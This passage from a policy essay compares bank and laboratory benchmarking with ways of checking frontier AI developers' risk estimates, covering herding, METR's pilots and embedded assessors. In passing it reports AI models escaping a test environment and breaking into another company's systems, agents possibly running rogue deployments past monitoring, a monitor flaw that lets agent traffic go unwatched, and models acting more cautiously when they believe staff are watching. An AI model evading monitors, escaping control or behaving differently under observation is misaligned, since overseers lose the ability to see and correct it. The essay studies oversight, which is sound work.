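Some disagreement may be worth keeping. The Basel Committee's view that uniform modelling could create instability rests on how banks behave in markets. If all banks used the same model, they would tend to buy the assets it rated as safe and sell them together when the ratings worsened. A regulatory expert at JP Morgan similarly warned in *Internal model cull to create 'perverse incentives'*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, that limits on internal models could push banks into the same assets. But the Committee also warned that excessive variation undermines the credibility of capital ratios and distorts competition.

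The banking industry gave its fullest defence of variety in 2016, after the Committee proposed to stop banks from using internal models for several kinds of lending, including loans to other banks and to the largest companies. The Institute of International Finance (2016), a trade association of large banks, replied that the differences between banks' figures came from three sources: national laws and accounting rules, real differences in banks' portfolios and risk practices, and the assumptions that modellers chose. It wanted regulators to harmonise only differences of the third kind.

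The Institute's main complaint was that a blunt common rule can make different risks look the same. In one of its examples, two companies borrow $10 million each for five years, one with a credit rating of A+ and the other with a weaker BBB+. Under the proposed common rule for countries that don't allow external ratings, both loans would have a risk weight of 75%. Under a bank's internal model, the weights would start at about 40% and 71%. Under the common rule, a bank that lent only to A+ companies would therefore look no safer than one that lent only to BBB+ companies. The Institute used the phrase "illusion of comparability" for similar effects of capital floors and coarse risk categories.

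The Institute had also surveyed 43 banks and found that they made many technical choices differently. For example, a modeller's choice of which years to treat as a downturn could change the average estimate of loss given default by up to 8%. This is good evidence that banks' estimates can differ without bad faith. But the Institute's members stood to face higher capital requirements under the proposals, and an optimistic bank could use any of these choices to disguise its optimism.

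The industry defended only some of the variation, however. The Institute accepted that unexplained differences had to shrink, and its members had agreed on 78 recommendations, many of them for harmonising their models. Carr (2015), also of the Institute, had already called the differences too large in *Risk modelling*, while defending part of them as legitimate. BNP Paribas (2013), a French bank, even wanted regulators to use benchmarking exercises to correct questionable differences, provided that the exercises did not cause herd behaviour. These arguments count against replacing every bank's model with a common formula, but not against comparing the models. AI supervisors could sensibly use the same distinction between differences to keep and differences to question.

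Bankers do sometimes distrust one another's methods. *Why banks don't believe each other's IRRBB models*, another Risk.net article, describes risk managers who doubted the assumptions competitors made about deposits when measuring interest rate risk, and who grew more suspicious after regulators ran a test for outliers. A supervisor has more reason to ask about a difference if competitors with the same expertise find it implausible.

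The Institute argued that a shortage of past losses makes a type of loan hard to model but is also a sign that the loan is fairly safe. An AI developer could make the same argument from the absence of catastrophes, but this would be dangerous. This year's borrowers usually resemble last year's, whereas a new frontier model may be able to do things that no earlier model could.

Banks can cause a market crash by agreeing about a model. Frontier AI developers don't create that risk, but using different methods still helps them because one team may catch a danger that another team's tests miss. A common exercise could erode this benefit if developers prepared for it at the expense of their other work. In a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Michael Barr raised this concern about changes to American stress tests, in which the Fed uses its own models to project banks' losses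 in an imagined crisis. He expected banks to invest less in their own risk management and concentrate on the Fed's models, which could produce a "model monoculture". The value of variety is a reason to design the comparison carefully rather than avoid it, since an AI supervisor could reduce the danger by changing the reference cases often and letting each developer use its own method for its first answer.

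### When comparison changes the answers

The most serious objection is that developers might change their answers because they expect them to be compared. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes described a newspaper contest in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average choice of all the readers. A sensible contestant ignores her own taste and guesses what the others will pick, knowing that they are guessing too. If a supervisor treats distance from the median as a fault, developers have a similar reason to guess the median.

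Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how concern for reputation can have the same effect. In their model, managers decide one after another whether to invest, each with some private information about the investment. A manager may be smart or dumb, and employers try to work out which from the decisions and their results. The key assumption, as summarised in Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011), is that smart managers each see a piece of the same truth while dumb managers see unrelated noise, so smart managers tend to agree. A manager who copies the previous one therefore looks smart, and if the investment fails, the two share the blame. A manager who decides differently and fails looks dumb. It can therefore be rational to ignore strong private evidence and imitate the earlier manager.

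*Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2000) found that managers in this model generally herd even if smart managers' information is not correlated. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a later model in which people with a high reputation herd less, and experts herd more when their information is highly correlated. Both conditions may matter for AI, because a small developer would have more reason than Anthropic or OpenAI to fear looking foolish, and developers rely on some of the same outside tests. System cards also come out one at a time, so a company can read its competitors' conclusions before it writes its own.

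Something close to this happened with LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate calculated from banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs. The FSA (2012), then Britain's financial regulator, described how journalists noticed at the start of the financial crisis that Barclays was submitting higher figures than other banks, and asked whether it was having trouble raising money. Barclays believed the other banks' figures were too low, but its senior managers worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told staff to reduce the submissions. The FSA's *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR* lists these reductions among the bank's offences, along with changes made to benefit its traders. Because the pressure came from the press, a supervisor's promise not to punish outliers would not have removed it.

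A comparison of AI developers' estimates could miss the most important answer. Suppose five developers estimate how many percentage points a reference model adds to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task. Four believe the answer is 3, 4, 4 and 5, respectively. The fifth believes it is 10, because it has run a private experiment in which novices did alarmingly well. The supervisor questions any developer whose answer is more than 3 points from the median, which the fifth developer expects to be 4.

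If the fifth developer reports 10, it will be questioned, which it estimates would mean a loss of 5 units in staff time and delay. If it lies and reports 4, there is a one-in-five chance that the truth will come out and it will lose 15 units, an expected loss of 3. It could report 7, at the edge of the permitted range, but it would be questioned if the median were slightly lower than expected, and in this example a small lie carries the same expected loss as a large one. So it reports 4. The supervisor receives 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5, and does not learn about the experiment.

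The table shows how the fifth developer's choice changes under different rules.

| Supervisor's rule | Cost of reporting 10 | Cost of reporting 4 | Cheaper answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question high and low outliers | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Question only low outliers | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Question only low outliers but publish every answer by name, with bad headlines costing 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Question all outliers, but use sealed answers and an unfamiliar case, so that a guess at the median fails half the time | At most 5 | 5.5 | 10 |
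| Question all outliers, but reduce the cost to 1 for a developer that submits written reasons with its answer | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Questioning only low outliers protects a developer with alarming evidence, unless that developer fears publicity instead of the supervisor. A developer that honestly believes the answer is 0.5 still faces questioning, which carries a penalty of 5, so it also reports 4. An optimistic developer would do the same, and the supervisor would no longer see the low estimates it was looking for.

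If the supervisor collects every answer before revealing any, developers can't copy one another directly. They can still guess the median answer, particularly if the case resembles a model whose system card they have all read. In the example, a developer gains by lying only if that guess is wrong less than 40% of the time, so the supervisor should choose cases for which the usual answer isn't obvious.

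If a supervisor gives credit for documented dissent, a developer with good reasons can depart from the median in either direction. The supervisor would question only low answers that the reasons failed to explain. However, an optimistic developer can also write reasons, and a supervisor may find them hard to reject, since even bank supervisors accept most of the explanations they receive.

Supervisors can also treat too much agreement as a warning. Under Article 78, the EU rule on comparing banks' models, they must pay particular attention to approaches with unusually low or high diversity. If five developers gave almost identical answers to a difficult question, a supervisor could ask each to share its private test results and any internal disagreement.

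These measures weaken the herding objection but don't eliminate it. The numbers in the example are invented and the evidence comes from finance, so it is uncertain how strongly AI developers would herd. A shared reference model should reduce herding somewhat, because a high estimate would not look like an admission about the developer's own product, as Barclays' figures did about the bank. But agreement between developers would still be weak evidence that a model is safe.

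### Recording choices without prescribing them

A milder way to learn from disagreement is to have developers record their choices. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI through its AI Office. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide which of their judgment calls are worth disclosing, and often present those calls as technical methods. Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which a developer has to make a choice that science alone can't settle. Each developer would record its decision and principles at each point, but the Office would not tell it what to decide.

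One of her examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous tasks, which left testers unsure whether it could have done them. OpenAI counted refusals as successes because it preferred to risk overstating the model's ability rather than missing it. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 30 and fails 30. Under OpenAI's rule it scores 70%, while a developer that counted refusals as failures would report 40%. Both methods are defensible, and a reader who didn't know the scoring rules differed could mistake the gap for a difference between models.

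Martino Lena also points to a harder choice. OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. Better tests could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone would still have to decide how much deterioration is acceptable.

The taxonomy leaves room for honest disagreement, since developers would explain their choices and the Office would not presume that unusual ones are wrong. It would also let the Office see which developers were consistently outliers. But unless developers assessed the same case, the Office could not tell how much a choice affected the final verdict. In the example, the treatment of refusals makes a 30-point difference only because the model refused 30 tasks, and it would make no difference for a model that refused none. The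 Office could therefore ask developers to fill in the taxonomy alongside their answers to a reference case. It would also have to decide whether to publish the entries, because a public record would show every developer which choices were normal and make unusual ones harder to defend.

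## The case for outside assessment of each developer instead

If developers may slant their answers once a supervisor compares them, the supervisor could get its own estimate instead of relying on theirs. It could examine each developer itself or send in an outside assessor, a separate organisation that judges the developer's models or practices. On this view, comparing the estimates of five companies achieves little if all five benefit from being lenient. The median of five lenient estimates is still lenient, and a comparison can expose only a company that is more lenient than its competitors.

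An outside assessor can also examine a developer's practices, which an exercise with a shared reference case would leave out. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Five developers could have agreed perfectly about a reference model without anyone finding that gap, but an assessor with access to Anthropic's systems might have found it. Bank supervision also offers some support for outside assessment, since supervisors had often found a bank's problems by other means before benchmarking could reveal them.

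### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tried something close to this in early 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For each company, METR asked whether AI agents working inside it could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going despite the company's security and monitoring. METR divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed, given the safeguards).

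Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR ran its own tests and used system cards and other published work. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR wrote one public report. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

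METR assessed companies over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March, instead of assessing each model at its release. This avoids the mismatched dates and versions of system cards. With one question, one period and one assessor, the pilot had much of what a bank supervisor needs for a benchmarking exercise. However, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

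The other terms also favored the companies. Any company could leave before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left, so readers can't tell whether any company dropped out besides the four that stayed. The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it admits was subjective. Several interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

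The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was an improvement on earlier arrangements, which required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. But METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this sometimes led it to leave out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question.

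METR stands by its conclusions, and these terms may well have been necessary to get four competitors to take part in a first trial. The most worrying term is the one that let a company withdraw without being named. A company that expected an unfavorable report had a reason to leave, so a series of such exercises could mostly cover companies with favorable results. A rule that METR would name any company that withdrew would remove much of that incentive, though it might also discourage companies from joining.

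### A disagreement about Anthropic's threshold

METR later disagreed directly with a developer's risk judgment when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The section covers the risk that AI could speed up AI research so much that people can no longer manage the results. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

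According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version of Anthropic's framework that took effect in July sets two conditions for crossing this kind of threshold. The company must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating the work rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment, and she thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

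Anthropic stated publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read, and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

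A comparison of developers is meant to find this kind of gap. METR and Anthropic judged the same models against the same threshold, and METR had seen much of Anthropic's evidence. Only Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the answer, placed the models below the threshold. Anthropic also sounded more confident in public than in private, which is perhaps more telling than its disagreement with METR because a difference in method can't easily explain it. A benchmarking exercise that collected only official answers would have missed that difference in confidence.

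But the case does not show that Anthropic's judgment was biased. An indicator of 1.97 is so close to 2 that an honest assessor could judge either that the threshold had been crossed or that it had not, and METR said only that a crossing was plausible. METR's measurements are also imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that a composite benchmark score had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The public wording might also have been firmer because Anthropic was simplifying a long argument or leaving out confidential figures.

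Anthropic's position later moved closer to METR's. Cotra notes that by early November the company had stated in its S-1 (the document an American company files before selling shares to the public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Its models had improved since July, so the change doesn't prove that the August statement was too low. Different incentives may also explain the change, since investors can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its S-1.

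METR and Anthropic had already disagreed on this subject. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review in May because it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR has therefore twice found Anthropic's case more reassuring than the evidence justified. That is a reason to look further, but both disagreements involve the same company, subject and assessor. If METR had the same access to OpenAI and Google and disagreed with them by as much, METR might be strict or the whole industry might be lenient. Counting such disagreements without assessing the other companies would also penalise Anthropic for giving METR access.

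### Assessors inside the company

Outside assessors have mostly tested models through an external interface before release, which shows little about how a company uses and monitors its models internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI proposal (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), argues that developers should give assessors employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually at the company's offices. Nuclear regulators and bank supervisors already inspect companies this way.

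Two short trials show what this access can achieve. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one, changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so Anthropic was much less likely to monitor it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

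The other trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could ask staff how OpenAI had put together the data they were analysing, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first had limitations. But they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

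Charnock and colleagues want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. An assessor could ask for anything else, and a developer that refused would have to explain why. Assessors would work continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and whether the models are aligned with what their developers intend. They would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer could redact sensitive information but not a finding that was merely unfavorable, and the assessor would tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

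Under the proposal, a named senior employee would be responsible for the developer's response to problems the assessors found, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would publish a plan for adopting the recommendations it accepted. As the practice matured, assessors would take the most serious unresolved concerns to government. These steps resemble the follow-up duty in European bank supervision, except that a developer would first have to agree to them.

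Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary assessment can expose a well-intentioned company to legal and reputational trouble while protecting a competitor that refuses. One remedy they mention is a clause that lets a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes its findings. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would bring back the main weakness of METR's pilot.

Some of the proposal is already happening. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has committed to giving similar access.

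### Whether companies act on what assessors find

An independent estimate reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for evidence of such action in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

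The study classed 179 findings as significant risks and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of them (86%). Governments did little more. The study documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies ignore outsiders, because the study counts a response only if the company itself publishes a specific measure, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly attributes it to the finding. If OpenAI had fixed the refusal problem that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra without publishing the change and crediting SecureBio, the study would have counted it as no response. Casper also co-wrote GovAI's proposal, so he was already arguing for stronger procedures. Even so, outsiders currently cannot tell a quiet fix from inaction, and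 a supervisor with its own estimate would still need a rule that made companies answer.

### How independent the assessors are

Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial criteria unusually well. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units they normally charge for.

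Outside assessors usually depend on the developer for access. METR lists 15 reports on its evaluations of particular models or groups of models, and it worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. To assess an unreleased American model, an assessor needs the company's cooperation and will need it again for the next model.

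The terms of that cooperation have varied widely within a single year. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

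| Assessment | Main evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March 2026 (METR) | Internal models and non-public information | Redaction and silent exit; no veto over the public report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 (METR) | Mostly information from Anthropic | Could edit the summary |
| Misalignment section, October 2026 (Jurkovic and colleagues) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto and redaction |
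| Automated research section, November 2026 (METR) | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data | Redaction, which METR could disclose |
| Embedded assessment, proposed (Charnock and colleagues) | The same access as comparable staff | Narrow redaction; the assessor keeps editorial control |

All of these are outside assessments, but they deserve different degrees of trust. The Mythos 5.1 summary is fairly close to a second opinion on the developer's own figures. Deeper access doesn't solve everything, since METR had to omit most of its most informative evidence from its wider assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), at Anthropic's request.

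Working inside a company may also weaken an assessor's independence. Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects auditors who join staff for Friday drinks to find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. But he also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The contact that informs assessors may therefore also make them lenient. Bank supervisors face the same problem, and American law makes some senior examiners wait a year before doing paid work for a bank they have supervised. A similar rule for AI assessors would at least stop them from hoping for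 a job at the company they were judging.

A model's behaviour can also depend on who is assessing it. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who it said the user was. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when told the user was an AI lab employee. An embedded assessor who uses an employee's account could therefore see slightly safer behaviour than the public does.

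There are also few people who can do this work. By Bot Mutiny's account, METR's October assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks, on one question at one company. If each of GovAI's three areas needed a team of that size, continuous coverage of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would take about 38 people. The companies would consider that a small team, but it is a lot of people for a field with few qualified organisations and no agreed audit standard. A regulator might also find little variety among those organisations. METR, for example, also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with Britain's AI Security Institute, so a government might have trouble getting a second opinion on METR's work that didn't involve METR.

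Assessors may also share developers' assumptions, because they read the same research and often use the same tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it investigated Anthropic. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Those forecasts may not measure quite the same thing as Anthropic's private estimate of just under two times, but they suggest that disinterested outsiders can be more optimistic than the developer. Access seems to have mattered more here than the absence of a commercial motive.

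Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that scientists have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly. She concludes that assessors should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the assessors too. This is a good answer to the worry that assessors will be too friendly to companies, but it works only as far as companies allow publication.

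### An anchor for the comparison

An outside assessor can provide an independent view of how high the risk is, which developers' own estimates can't. If every developer halves its estimate, the usual measures of relative spread don't change, but each developer's distance from an outside estimate does. A regulator could use that distance to compare developers even when they are assessing different models.

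Suppose one assessor visits three developers. Each developer estimates how many percentage points its own model adds to a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task, and the assessor separately makes the same estimate for each model. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Developer | Developer's estimate | Assessor's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 2 |
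| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The gaps suggest that C is the company to worry about, whereas the developers' estimates alone suggest B and make C's model look about as safe as A's. C still has the largest gap if the assessor is too strict and rates every model 2 points too high, because the corrected gaps are 0 for A, 0 for B and 4 for C.

The calculation assumes that the assessor is equally strict with every company, which requires similar evidence from each. If A and B withheld their most alarming results, the assessor would underestimate their risk, and C could look optimistic only because it disclosed more. C might also have a sound reason for its lower figure that the assessor didn't accept. The regulator would have to investigate both possibilities before drawing conclusions about C's motives.

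METR's work shows why an assessor needs information about other developers. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate fell to 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An assessor who studies only Anthropic would struggle to choose between these explanations.

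Comparison is therefore still useful alongside outside assessment, though outside assessment would be the better choice for a regulator that could do only one and had real powers of access. METR's pilot came close to combining the two. A regulator could repeat the pilot but require each company to submit its own answer before METR gave its view, and receive all the private reports itself. It could also ask for developers' estimates more often than assessors could visit, and send its few qualified assessors first to the company whose answers had moved furthest from the others' without an obvious reason.

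## Whether developers can be given the same model to assess

Bank supervisors can describe an imaginary portfolio in a few pages and send it to every bank. AI developers need more than a description, because someone has to run a model before anyone can judge it, and the most capable models belong to the companies whose judgment is in question. A supervisor therefore has to supply a reference case, and different kinds of case test different parts of a developer's work.

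### Three kinds of reference case

The simplest choice is an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone download and run it. Each developer tests the same version and submits a risk judgment. This comes closest to what developers normally do, but it mixes two sources of disagreement. One developer may draw out more of the model's ability than another, or may see more danger in the same ability.

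Alternatively, the organiser can secretly give a model some property, such as a hidden goal or a concealed ability, and ask developers to find it. To conceal an ability, the organiser could record the model's score on a set of tasks, train the model to underperform on them, and see how much of the original score each developer recovers. Because the organiser knows the answer, this design measures accuracy. It reveals little about leniency, since a developer can find the property without deciding how dangerous it is.

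The organiser isolates judgment by running every test itself and sending all developers the same results, without a conclusion. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is a partial precedent. It covers the risk that the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, so three groups judged the same case. But the reviewers were responding to a report that had already concluded that the risk was very low, though not fully negligible, which may have influenced them.

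In all three designs, the organiser has to hold constant the conditions that vary between published verdicts and make them hard to compare. The table shows one way to do this.

| Condition | Open-weight model | Model with a planted property | File of test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | One published set of parameters | One private model, which the organiser hosts | One snapshot behind every result |
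| Elicitation budget | For example, 500 staff hours and a set amount of computing | The same, with equal access to the model's internals and training data | None; the file states what the organiser spent |
| Tools | Each developer's own, then a common set | A common set | Listed in the file |
| Assumed safeguards | None, then a common set | None | A common set, described in the file |
| Threat scenario | For example, one novice with six months and an ordinary laboratory | For a concealed ability, a named set of tasks | The same as for the open-weight model |
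| Answer format | Percentage points added to the novice's chance of success, with a range, and a verdict under the developer's own framework | A short list of suspected properties, or the highest score reached | The same as for the open-weight model |

A supervisor would learn most by having developers test an open-weight model and then assess it again from an identical file of test results. Suppose five developers test the model and estimate that it adds 1, 3, 4, 6 and 12 percentage points to a novice's chance of success. They then read the file and estimate 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates shrinks from 11 points to 3, so most of the original disagreement came from how they tested the model. Different employees should read the file, because those who tested the model can't forget what they saw.

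### Scoring answers as laboratories do

Laboratories that test food, water or blood already have a routine for this kind of comparison. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends samples of the same material to many laboratories and scores what they report. According to Chemical Proficiency Testing's *CPT Statistical Manual* (2019), which describes an Australian government scheme, the organiser assesses whether the samples are sufficiently alike, then establishes an assigned value, which stands in for the truth, and a target standard deviation. The usual score is

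z = (x − X) / s

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and s is the standard deviation that the organiser considers appropriate for this kind of measurement. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a 2024 leaflet from a European network of chemists, gives the conventional limits. A score between −2 and 2 is acceptable, a score beyond 2 in either direction is a warning, and a score of 3 or more in either direction is unacceptable and calls for action.

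Suppose four laboratories measure lead in water, and the organiser has set X at 10 micrograms per litre and s at 0.8. The last column of the table shows z′, a variant for cases where the organiser is unsure of X. Eurachem recommends it when u, the uncertainty of X, exceeds 0.3 times s. The organiser then divides by the square root of s² + u² instead of by s. Here u is 0.6, so the denominator rises from 0.8 to 1.

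| Laboratory | Result (micrograms per litre) | z | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.6 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| B | 8.9 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
| C | 7.9 | −2.6 (warning) | −2.1 (warning) |
| D | 12.6 | 3.25 (unacceptable) | 2.6 (warning) |

An organiser that is unsure of the right answer has to be less sure that laboratory D is wrong. AI supervisors would have this problem constantly, because they often lack a true value for X. A chemist can prepare water with a known amount of lead, but nobody knows how to make a model that adds exactly 4 percentage points to a novice's chance of making a weapon. Even a test score shows only the minimum a model can do, because better elicitation might raise it. Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on whose framework is used.

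The organiser could set X from the participants' own results, which Eurachem lists as an accepted option. The score would then measure distance from the group rather than from the truth, so a laboratory that was right when the others were wrong would fail. The score also needs a value for s. The international standard on proficiency testing (ISO, 2022) lists several sources for this value: expert opinion, earlier rounds, a general model, a previous study of the measurement method, and data from the same round. AI developers have had no earlier rounds, so a supervisor might be tempted to use data from the same round.

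If X is the ordinary mean of five developers' answers and s is their ordinary standard deviation, no answer can have a z-score above 1.79, however extreme it is. Suppose four developers report 4 and the fifth reports 1,000. The mean is 203.2 and the standard deviation is about 445, so the fifth developer's z-score is 1.79, which is acceptable, because its own answer raises both the mean and the standard deviation. A score of 3 is possible only with at least eleven participants. A supervisor could use the median and a trimmed standard deviation, as the EBA does, or ask experts to set s in advance. Either way, z-scores would work best on cases with a planted ability, for which the organiser knows X.

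### Seven teams and an ammonia plant

Teams of risk analysts have already assessed the same complicated system in parallel, and their results suggest how much disagreement a supervisor should expect from assessors with no commercial stake in the outcome. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams from consultancies, research institutes, a university and a British regulator analysed the same ammonia storage plant in a project called ASSURANCE. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how the teams received common documents, visited the site once and could put questions to the staff. Each team then identified possible accidents, and most estimated how often these would happen and how far the gas would spread. To make comparison easier, all the teams also assessed a common list of 11 accidents.

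In the first estimates, the highest annual frequency for the rupture of a 10-inch pipe was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of the variation in estimates arose because the teams interpreted the questions differently. For another pipe, one team considered a 10-metre section and others considered nearly a kilometre. Some teams allowed for the hours when equipment stood idle, and others assumed that it ran all year.

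The organisers then fixed the length of every pipe at 10 metres, set common hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and asked for new estimates. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest, before and after this change, for the six teams that estimated frequencies.

| Accident | Before common inputs | After common inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
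| Rupture or disconnection at the truck unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

For most accidents, the remaining spread was between tenfold and a hundredfold. The truck's tank was an exception because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold when it recalculated. Shared inputs therefore usually help, but they can also reveal disagreement that different inputs had hidden.

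The truck unloading arm shows why a supervisor shouldn't simply discard an outlier. One team divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange (the joint between two pipes) and a bad connection. Failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated its result. Without that team, the highest estimate would have been only 40 times the lowest. Lauridsen and colleagues call the team's estimate exceptionally pessimistic, and they may be right, but the team at least tried to estimate causes that had no data. An AI developer that reported an unusually high risk might have done the same.

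The teams also disagreed about how far the lethal zone would extend after the catastrophic rupture of a pressurised tank, with estimates ranging from 570 to 3,800 metres. A local planner who relied on one team would have allowed houses where another expected deaths. The teams also interpreted "catastrophic" differently. For the refrigerated tank, some assumed that the whole tank vanished and released everything at once, others that the inner steel tank broke but the concrete wall around it held, and one that part of the roof failed. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario as the most important source of uncertainty. AI developers may disagree for the same reason if they have to assess "severe harm" or "meaningful help to a novice".

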